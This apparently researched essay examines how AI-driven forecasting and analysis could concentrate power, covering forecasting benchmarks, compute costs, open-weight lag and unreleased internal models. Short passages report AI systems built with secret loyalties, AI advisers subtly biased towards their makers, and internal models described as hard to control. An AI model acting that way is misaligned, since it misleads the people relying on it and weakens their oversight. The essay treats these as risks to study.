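# How AI's effects on forecasting and understanding could concentrate power

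## How understanding events gives power, and what AI might change

Power concentration is a shift of control over important decisions to fewer people. In governments and companies, force and money are the familiar causes. Unequal understanding is a less obvious cause, because people who understand what is happening early can buy, hire or lobby before others notice that anything has changed. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers and the head of at least one AI company argued that AI could greatly increase this advantage, though some of them think AI could also reduce it.

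In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber. They say an actor has power to the extent that it can get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They count control over facts and knowledge as a kind of power, alongside economic, political and military power, and suggest that unequal access to AI analysis could tilt "the balance of knowledge power". They call concentration extreme only when a small group disempowers most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. People can't contest something they don't know is happening, so understanding matters in extreme cases as well as everyday ones.

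Researchers in this area use the word "epistemics" for how people and institutions work out what is true, what is likely to happen and what to do about it. For example, a patient might get a second opinion before an operation. One part of epistemics is sense-making, which means forming a usable picture of current events from scattered information. Passengers on a stopped train do this when they put together a garbled announcement, a news alert and the sight of fire engines. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance of rain. Strategic analysis means weighing choices while considering how opponents might act. A baker thinking about opening a second shop might consider whether the supermarket across the road would respond by cutting its bread prices.

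AI could be good at one of these and poor at another. Forecasts are also much easier to check, because we can see whether it rained but not what would have happened if the baker had chosen the strategy she turned down. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes hypothetical AI tools for both kinds of work. One would let anyone type in a question about the future and get back an estimate as good as that of a superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Another would let people explore the likely consequences of different courses of action.

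### Three routes to concentrated power

In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 introductory article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explains how understanding fits into the larger worry about AI and power. She notes that large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. If AI systems can automate that work, a small group no longer has to convince a large workforce that its plans are acceptable. Hadshar describes three dynamics that could turn this new capacity into control over important decisions.

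The first is the power grab, an attempt to take control of an institution by illegitimate means, such as a coup. A head of state might push for military AI that obeys him personally, or a company might build secret loyalties into systems that a government later buys. The second is economic forces, which can concentrate power without anyone breaking the law. If AI companies come to pay most of a country's taxes, its government has less reason to look after citizens whose work it no longer needs. The third is epistemic interference, Hadshar's name for the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers erosion that nobody intends.

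Hadshar worries most about the three dynamics in combination. Whoever seizes a leading company or a government finds it easier to get rich and to control what people hear. Concentrated wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. When most people cannot follow events, attempts to amass wealth or seize power meet less opposition. The article describes these five of the six possible links, and Hadshar adds the sixth, from wealth to understanding, in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. Investigators hired by a rich person today work at human speed and can take a long time to answer a complicated question. The same money might soon put millions of AI copies to work on it at once. If she is right, wealth and understanding can each increase the other, and this process can begin without a coup.

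Better analysis could also directly help people seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, treats exclusive access to certain AI capabilities as one of three risk factors for a coup. These capabilities include strategic planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyber offence. A president or chief executive with sole access would have unprecedented help with political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in constitutional safeguards. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He lists strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" among four uses of AI that could help someone seize or entrench power. He grants that democracies have legitimate uses for such advice, and he includes AI companies among the actors to worry about. Both works are about AI that surpasses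 the best human experts. They make a good case that such an advantage would be dangerous, but how large it would be in practice is a separate question.

### From accident to intent

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours names four factors that could wear away people's understanding:

- Lack of transparency. Companies and governments have reasons to hide what they do with AI, especially if someone inside them is seeking power. Even an honest developer may find it hard to show what its systems can do without leaking sensitive information.
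- The speed of AI progress. Events may move so fast that no human can keep up unaided, which favours whoever has the best AI and the most computing power.
- Biased AI advisers. People may come to depend on AI to make sense of the world, while its advice leans subtly towards the company that built it. The company may have trained it to lean that way, or nobody may have thought about how its training would skew it.
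- Persuasion and manipulation campaigns. Hadshar's example is lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, complete with money and AI help for the next election. She adds that people's defences may already be quite good, and that AI may not improve much on what human persuaders can do.

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she arranges the dangers differently, along a spectrum. At one end, nobody is trying to confuse anyone, but technology changes faster than people can follow, and the tools they need arrive late because developers have stronger competitive reasons to build AI for research or war than for clear thinking. In the middle is unequal access, where some actors understand events much better than everyone else because they have better models, more data and newer chips. At the other end, powerful actors spread propaganda or tune AI models to filter information in their own interest.

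The four factors do not all fit neatly on this spectrum. Persuasion campaigns clearly belong at the deliberate end, but secrecy and biased advice can be deliberate or result from neglect. Speed arises by accident, but it mainly benefits the people with the best AI, so it also causes unequal access.

An investment fund or a ministry with far better analysis could gain an advantage over everyone else without deceiving anyone, and measures against deception would not prevent this. Such unequal access is easy to overlook because it involves no wrongdoing. An article by Forethought on how AI could affect epistemics, for example, sorts the possibilities into good effects, unintended bad ones and malicious "ugly" ones, and mentions unequal access mainly as a reason to expect abuse.

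### The level of understanding and the gap in understanding

Whether AI will be good or bad for epistemics is two questions. One is about the level of understanding, meaning how well people in general grasp what is going on. The other is about the gap in understanding, meaning how much better the best-informed actors grasp it than everyone else does. Imagine a test of 100 questions about current events and where they are heading, on which most people get 40 right and the best-informed get 50. Cheap AI then raises most people's score to 60, while much more expensive AI raises the best-informed to 90. Both groups understand more than before, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 30.

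| | The gap narrows | The gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| The level rises | Checking a claim becomes cheap, and specialist knowledge reaches anyone who needs it | Everyone has a good AI assistant, but a few also have private data, unreleased models and vast computing power |
| The level falls | Unreliable information confuses everyone, the powerful included | Most people lose track of events while a small elite keeps a clear view |

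Three of these four futures resemble ones Forethought describes. The top left is close to its hopeful world, though even there some people have better tools than others. The bottom left is close to its bleak one, in which companies and states with a lot of computing power train their AI on the same polluted information as everyone else and gradually understand less of what is happening. They still manage to distract the public and outmanoeuvre their critics, so a group can apparently hold on to power without understanding much. Forethought raises the bottom-right case in a footnote, where elites stay well informed and deliberately keep everyone else uninformed. It does not know which of the two bleak versions is more likely or more worrying.

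Hadshar expects roughly the top-right outcome. Her interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that cheap, widely shared AI tools might leave everybody better informed. Hadshar agreed that AI would by default make the search for truth a lot better than it could be without AI, but not that the powerful would lose their lead. Organisations such as the US government, Google and OpenAI hold enormous amounts of data, which they can use to train better models and discover new facts. She also expects the best models to be proprietary or state-owned, leaving everyone else with open or publicly released ones.

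Her baseline is how well people could understand the world without AI. Understanding could be better than that and still be worse than it is today, because AI may also make the world harder to understand. Forethought expects both people's capacity to process information and the complexity of what they have to process to rise. If complexity rises faster, the level of understanding falls even as everyone's tools improve. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose thirty authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is less optimistic about what will happen by default. It says AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics" but that this will not happen by itself. It points to manipulation, to people handing over their thinking to machines, and to feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas humans and AI systems draw on. These mainly threaten the level of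 understanding, and a society could avoid them all and still have a very wide gap in understanding.

AI could also narrow the gap. In an article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar acknowledges that if commercial competition stays strong, consumers will get smarter and smarter models, which could even out differences in ability between people.

How well people understand events matters in different ways from how large the gap in understanding is between two sides. In a market or a negotiation, the gap matters, because a trader profits from knowing more than the other party, however much that party knows. Resistance to a power grab probably depends more on the level of understanding. Judges, journalists and voters do not need to understand events as well as a government's analysts to recognise that a leader is about to cancel an election, but they do need to recognise it in time and know that others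 have too. A wide enough gap can still undermine resistance, because the better-informed side can look for moves that its opponents will not understand until afterwards.

### How far Hadshar commits herself

In her article for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar calls epistemic interference the least well studied of the three dynamics. She warns that her list of four factors may leave out important things and include others that turn out not to be problems. She thinks epistemic interference probably wouldn't lead to extreme concentration on its own, and the experts she consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most. Davidson, her co-author on coups, considers power grabs more central than she does. In *New 80k problem profile*, the post that introduced the article, Hadshar calls the article a "waymarker" and says she found surprisingly little analysis of how epistemic interference would happen.

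In the same post, she makes the much bolder suggestion that epistemic interference might have an early point of no return, because a society that can no longer make sense of events will probably lose its other struggles too. This is consistent with her doubt that such interference would be enough on its own, since losing the ability to understand events could stop a society from defending itself without putting anyone in charge of it.

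In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (April 2026), Hadshar argues that control of information has historically played a significant part in coups and in democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of elections, courts, the press and other limits on a government. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, she argues, an aspiring autocrat would struggle to win the referendum or legislative majority that backsliding often relies on. She concedes that even then a strong enough executive could present the country with a fait accompli, or strike deals with powerful private actors against the public interest. She wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately argued one side, so it is a reason to take the mechanism seriously but little evidence of how strong it is.

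Whether AI concentrates power in this way depends first on whether extra spending on AI buys markedly better forecasts and plans. It may not, because most events may be too uncertain. It also matters who holds the advantage and for how long, since a lead that rivals or the public can close within months is worth much less than one that lasts. The holders must also be able to turn their advantage into wealth or control, and many well-informed people have neither. Finally, the outcome depends on whether everyone else can still respond. This would matter even if AI gave nobody better foresight, because a group with ordinary judgement and a great deal of money could still get its way among people too confused to stop it.

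## How well AI forecasts events, and whether spending more buys better forecasts

A single forecast is hard to grade. If someone gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may have been poor or just unlucky. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions. They most often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

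Suppose one forecaster gives a new bridge a 0.9 chance of opening on time, another gives it 0.6, and a third, who has no idea, gives it 0.5.

| Forecast | Score if the bridge opens on time | Score if it opens late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.6 improves the score by 0.15 if the bridge opens on time and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so the bolder forecast is better on average only when the true chance is above 75%. Because errors are squared, forecasters can also expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 from saying so and a worse score of 0.25 from saying 0.9. Even a forecaster who has the odds exactly right can't expect to beat 0.21 on an event with a 0.7 chance, because the event itself is uncertain.

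Differences between good forecasters look tiny on this scale. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compares those predictions with prices on the betting site Polymarket the day before the election. Over 16 races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning and Polymarket gave him 43%. He won, and that race accounts for about two fifths of the difference in scores.

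### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, usually with the help of search tools and several model calls. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built one at an AI lab of the hedge fund Bridgewater and describe it in *AIA Forecaster*.

The system runs several copies of a language model on the same question. Each copy searches news articles and uses the results to choose its next search. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, the model scored 0.123 without search and 0.114 when it could search this way with good sources (lower is better). When it had to write three search queries at the start and use the weaker of two search services, it scored 0.122, barely better than without search.

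The copies work independently, and their answers can differ a lot. One may miss a crucial article, and another may use the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind happen). Averaging the answers removes much of this noise.

Alur and colleagues had another model read all the answers and pick the best estimate, but this did worse than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results with a supervising model that looks for points on which the copies disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and only then produces a probability. For example, if one copy's forecast is based on a bill needing a two-thirds majority and another's on it needing a simple majority, the supervisor can search for the actual rule.

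The last stage corrects for timidity. Language models drift towards 0.5, and may give 0.6 to an event whose true probability is 0.85. Alur and colleagues use a standard correction, Platt scaling, which stretches the forecasts away from the middle. In its simplest form it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant *a*:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = *a* × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's forecast and p′ is the corrected one. If *a* is 2, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.69, 0.9 becomes 0.99, and 0.5 does not change.

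Other developers use much the same design. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the company Cassi AI's system, which led the institute's benchmark at the time. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and freshness. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final forecast.

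Tests of such systems on past events can be unreliable, because the systems may find the answer in their search results. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that reveals what the price did later, even when researchers restrict the search to older articles. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of their search results. They also ran their system on live markets, where the answer does not yet exist, and found it competitive, though the sample was modest.

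On 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower scores are better, one AI system scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for the general public. Its developers then built a harder test from 322 actively traded prediction markets on politics, economics and technology. On that test the system scored 0.126, worse than the market price at 0.111. Combining the two gave better forecasts than either one alone, so the AI's forecasts contained information that the market price had missed.

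### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench uses two kinds of question. Its software generates dataset questions from statistics such as share prices, economic series and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and many concern one-off events. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, since language models have an obvious advantage at looking up long data series.

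AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a test can also miss a real difference when it has too little data. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, a first for AI. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

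Good Judgment objected within days in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams beat individuals. The company also doubts that the market questions test much judgement, since one was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

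Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but its complaint about the baseline is fair. The humans and the AI systems never answered the same questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it admits that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until its results appear, ForecastBench can be used only to compare AI with superforecasters as they were in 2024, working without colleagues.

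Another problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so a system can do quite well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculates how well a system would score by copying alone. On the benchmark's index, higher is better and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50 points. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying the price. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6.

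Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is harsher than Dominus suggests, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the question. About a quarter of the systems on the leaderboard beat the older price.

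Anyone can read a market price for free, so an AI forecaster offers little private advantage on questions that a busy market already covers. But no market covers most of what a ministry or a company wants to know. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 76 questions from public platforms. Without seeing any prices, it scored 0.085, compared with 0.096 for the market price (lower is better). The sample is small, and the same system did worse than the busier markets, but the result suggests that AI can already forecast roughly as well as a modest prediction market on questions that have no market.

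### The narrowing gap on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids two of Good Judgment's objections, because it recruits human forecasters each season and lets them talk to each other. Developers enter bots to compete for a share of $175,000 a year in prizes (Metaculus, *FutureEval*), and a team of professionals answers some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus combined the answers of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. The bots had to answer within an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them to prevent copying.

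The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. If an event happens after the bots gave it 72% and the professionals 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.9), or about −10.5. Zero means a draw. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
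|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.26% less. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so it is not meaningful evidence that either team was better. The best individual forecasters are still human, though their lead has shrunk. In summer, four professionals finished ahead of every bot and six made the top ten, down from nine in spring.

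Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that humans took the first two places in spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading it and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind.

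By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best humans on questions with clear answers that arrive within months, though they had been plainly worse a year and a half earlier.

### Questions that AI still handles badly

Most of these tests measure how well AI predicts whether something will happen, but people with power more often want to know what will happen if they do something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier. An example is how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The AI systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The researchers still think AI is behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they would not guess whether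 it is better or worse than an average smart person. They were building a benchmark to find out.

Causal questions are even harder. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that the economy will probably be weak if the Democrats win. The reason may be that a weak economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then stays weak, so the forecast isn't evidence of how the Democrats would affect the economy. One remedy is to forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no study of how well it works.

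Causal forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are getting round this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can check a causal forecast by reloading a saved game, changing one decision and seeing what follows. A game is much simpler than a country, but the tests may show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary questions to causal ones.

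Open-ended questions are also a weakness. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news from January to March 2026 day by day in a simulation. AI agents search the articles available on each date and keep updating their forecasts on 330 questions. They get no list of possible answers, so an agent forecasting who will fill a post, for example, has to think of the candidates itself and spread its probability among up to five of them.

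Goel and colleagues use a variant of the Brier score in which a perfect forecast scores 1 and declining to answer scores 0. An agent that gives the right name a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.2 scores 0.80, while an agent that gives a wrong name 0.6 and the right one nothing scores −0.36. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, ranked the correct answer first on only 25% of questions. In more than a quarter of the cases where its final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 0.5. The open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored below 0 with their makers' recommended software, so they would have done better by not answering.

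The agents were also poor at revising their forecasts. When the researchers started several of them with a weak set of forecasts, none brought its score up to zero by the end of the three months, although the agents could see the negative scores as they came in. GPT 5.5 answered 31% of questions correctly when it faced each one separately, one day before the answer was due, but only 25% when it had to follow all the questions as the news came in. The tournaments barely test this second task, which is much closer to sense-making than answering a single well-formed question.

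Both humans and AIs have forecast AI progress poorly. Alexander notes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Some experts doubt that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. But AI specialists have sometimes predicted it better than superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten. If so, the people who build AI may see its effects coming earlier than a public that relies on general-purpose forecasters.

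### What more money buys

The most direct way to spend more on a forecast is to buy more inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer a question. Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 at all five of its reasoning settings, which control how long it reasons before answering. Accuracy rose through the lower settings, and the second-highest setting was significantly more accurate than those below it. The highest setting brought no further improvement.

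Spending more on reasoning also improves forecasts, up to a point. Wilson reports that Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in whether the model used a standard or a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting won all eight times. For GPT-5.1, the higher setting raised the average score on the bots' own scale from 4.6 to 11.3.

Where that point lies is much less certain. The FutureSim plateau comes from one model, and with 330 questions a gain of a percentage point or two could easily go undetected. A government or large company could also spend far more than the highest setting on a commercial product costs. Cost data are scarce. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) cite an audit in which none of eight papers on AI agents reported inference costs. They also warn that giving a system more tools and steps is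 not by itself evidence that it forecasts better. Nobody has published a good curve of accuracy against dollars, so the evidence doesn't support claims of either a steep return or a hard limit.

Adding more bots to a team seems to improve its forecasts only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten top bots did better than the top bot alone, but larger teams did worse. In summer, the team of ten scored −0.26 against the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Larger teams did worse partly because each extra bot was weaker than the ones before it. A rich actor could instead run a thousand copies of the best bot, but averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove the errors they share.

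In the FutureSim tests, GPT 5.5 answered 25% of questions correctly with a daily supply of news and 18% without it. Letting it search freely, rather than giving it the results of a single query, doubled its accuracy. If this holds generally, buying information that others lack might improve forecasts more than paying for a model to think longer about the same news.

For ordinary buyers, the price of forecasts has changed more than their accuracy. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Scott Alexander. His blog, Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast from the company FutureSearch that took five minutes and cost $8. The system cited 212 sources and put the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040 at 7%. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the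 question. All three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040. Though its forecast was cheap, FutureSearch reports in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) that its agent was at that point first of 163 bots in the summer Metaculus tournament.

Building a good forecaster doesn't take a fortune either. In the spring tournament, hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots and two of the top three. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered a Metaculus survey all used recent OpenAI models, which anyone can pay to use. But these are only the forecasters we can see. A fund with a much better system would have good reason to trade on it privately, and an AI company could use a model it has not released.

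Low prices narrow the gap in understanding by making expert-level forecasts available to charities, local newspapers and small firms that could never have hired superforecasters. But they also let large organisations ask far more questions. A buyer can get a thousand forecasts for $8,000, roughly what a single commission from human forecasters might cost. A ministry could ask about every supplier, opposition bill and regional election, and ask again each week. Each answer would be no better than one a citizen could buy for $8, but few citizens would know which questions to ask or have anyone to act on the answers.

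People who pay for specialist forecasting software can also get better forecasts months before users of ordinary chatbots do. Metaculus estimated that the software around a model is worth about nine months of model progress, and Alexander put the lead at about six months in November 2026. Such a lead matters if events move quickly, but it needs constant renewal.

### Whether uncertainty sets a ceiling

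The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no amount of spending will make AI forecasts much better than those of skilled humans. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they distinguish tasks such as chess, where human limitations are severe and machines can far surpass us, from tasks with a high "irreducible error", which comes from the randomness of events. They put forecasting in the second group and think that humans are already close to the limit of accuracy. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

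The Brier score makes the argument easy to state. If an event's true probability is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Skill can reduce only the second term. When *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who is off by ten percentage points expects 0.22. A superhuman AI could improve on that person's score by only 0.01. If most political questions are this uncertain, and good forecasters are usually within ten points, spending more can improve forecasts very little.

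The 2026 results are compatible with this view but don't confirm it. AI forecasters drew level with professionals, which would happen whether progress was about to stall, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, or was continuing steadily past human level. The bots' score improved by only one point between spring and summer, but that change is far from statistically significant (p = 0.784), and two seasons are too few to show a plateau. Astral Codex Ten expects the question to be settled within one or two years. The ceiling will look real if the bots still only match professionals by then, despite much stronger models.

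Some evidence suggests that today's best forecasts can still be improved. Alur and colleagues found that combining their AI's forecasts with market prices beat the prices alone, which could not happen if the prices already gave the true probabilities. In Metaculus's spring round, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the two teams' overall scores were almost equal because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. The teams were evidently making different mistakes, so some of those mistakes must have been avoidable. These results don't show whether the remaining room for improvement is large or only another 0.01.

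How much of an event's uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster knows. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI would release its model Grok 4 just after 4 July, and the market's probability of a release that year jumped to 95–99%. Until then, no amount of reasoning about public news could have removed traders' uncertainty, but people inside xAI presumably knew more. Kapoor and Narayanan could be right that everyone with access to the same news will end up forecasting about equally well. The largest differences in foresight would then be between people who have different information.

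## Who has the strongest AI and the knowledge it produces

Anyone can buy a forecast for $8, but outsiders can't buy the model an AI company is still testing, the data it has collected or a discovery it has decided to keep secret. Access to AI analysis is also unequal because some actors have far more computing power, and because governments and chosen partners get new models early. Researchers have properly measured only one part of this inequality, the gap between downloadable models and the best ones on sale.

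### Computing power and private data

Extra computing power may not make each answer much better, but it does produce more answers. Falling prices help small buyers but don't close the gap between how many answers they and large buyers can get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that September's best open-weight model scored three points below the best closed one on a common index, at 60% of the price. If the price of an analysis halves, a local newspaper that could afford ten a month can afford 20, and a ministry that could afford 10,000 can afford 20,000. The ministry still gets a thousand times as many. The newspaper catches up only if its extra ten analyses are worth more than the ministry's extra 10,000, which is possible if the ministry had already asked its most important questions.

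Private data is harder to share. A tax authority knows which firms are struggling before their investors do, and a payments company sees shoppers cutting back weeks before the official statistics appear. Both had this information before AI, but their staff could read only a small part of it. A model can search a million supplier emails and detect that several suppliers are short of the same component. AI therefore makes old files more valuable to whoever already has them, and giving everyone else the same model doesn't remove this advantage, because they don't have the files. The FutureSim tests measured how much ordinary news improves a model's forecasts, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the files of a bank or a ministry. Governments could narrow this part of the gap by publishing more of their data, though privacy limits how much they can release.

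### How far open-weight models trail

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, neither its maker nor a government can take it back. When such a model matches the best one on sale, nobody has exclusive control of that level of ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how long this takes by counting the days between a closed model reaching a benchmark score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

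Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla gets a similar figure from the length of the tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, each give an estimate for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public contents from those with secret contents.

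| Estimate | What the tests measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
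| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret tests | 8–10 months |

Three months may underestimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Developers can tune a model towards tests they have seen, sometimes unintentionally, and the lag grows by about four months on tests they haven't seen. None of these tests measures forecasting or strategic advice. The lag there could be longer, since the open-weight models did far worse than the best closed model in FutureSim.

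Open-weight models keep improving but remain behind the best closed models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls this "perpetual catch-up". Open models make a task cheap soon after it becomes possible, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

### Models that stay inside the companies

All these figures compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models, but the strongest models are not on sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, because the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some want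 to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

There is public evidence that the internal models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. But nobody has estimated how many months ahead the internal models are, and the people most alarmed by a model may also be the most likely to talk to a reporter about it. Mathematics is also an imperfect guide to political judgement, because a proof does not depend on what an opponent does next.

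Six days later, Anthropic announced two measures that affect the gap in opposite ways, which its chief executive set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported for CNN. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The training delay gives outsiders a little time to catch up because it holds back the company's own best model, but the release pause holds back only outsiders, since staff can go on using the models they have.

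Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in the AI race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A reader of that post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and would have spent the six weeks on the next stage anyway. The public cannot check this, but evaluators with access inside the company might be able to.

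Companies can therefore widen the gap in understanding without seeking any advantage. Holding back a model that might help with cyberattacks is prudent, but it also means that only the company's staff can use the model for analysis. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some people favour a compromise in which the company keeps the model internal but sells products built on it for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders would benefit in those fields, but the company would still decide what they could use the model for.

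### Early access for the US government

In the United States, the government can get a new model before the company's customers do. President Trump created the arrangement on 2 June 2026, in an order that the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It has three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
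2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to any other trusted partner.
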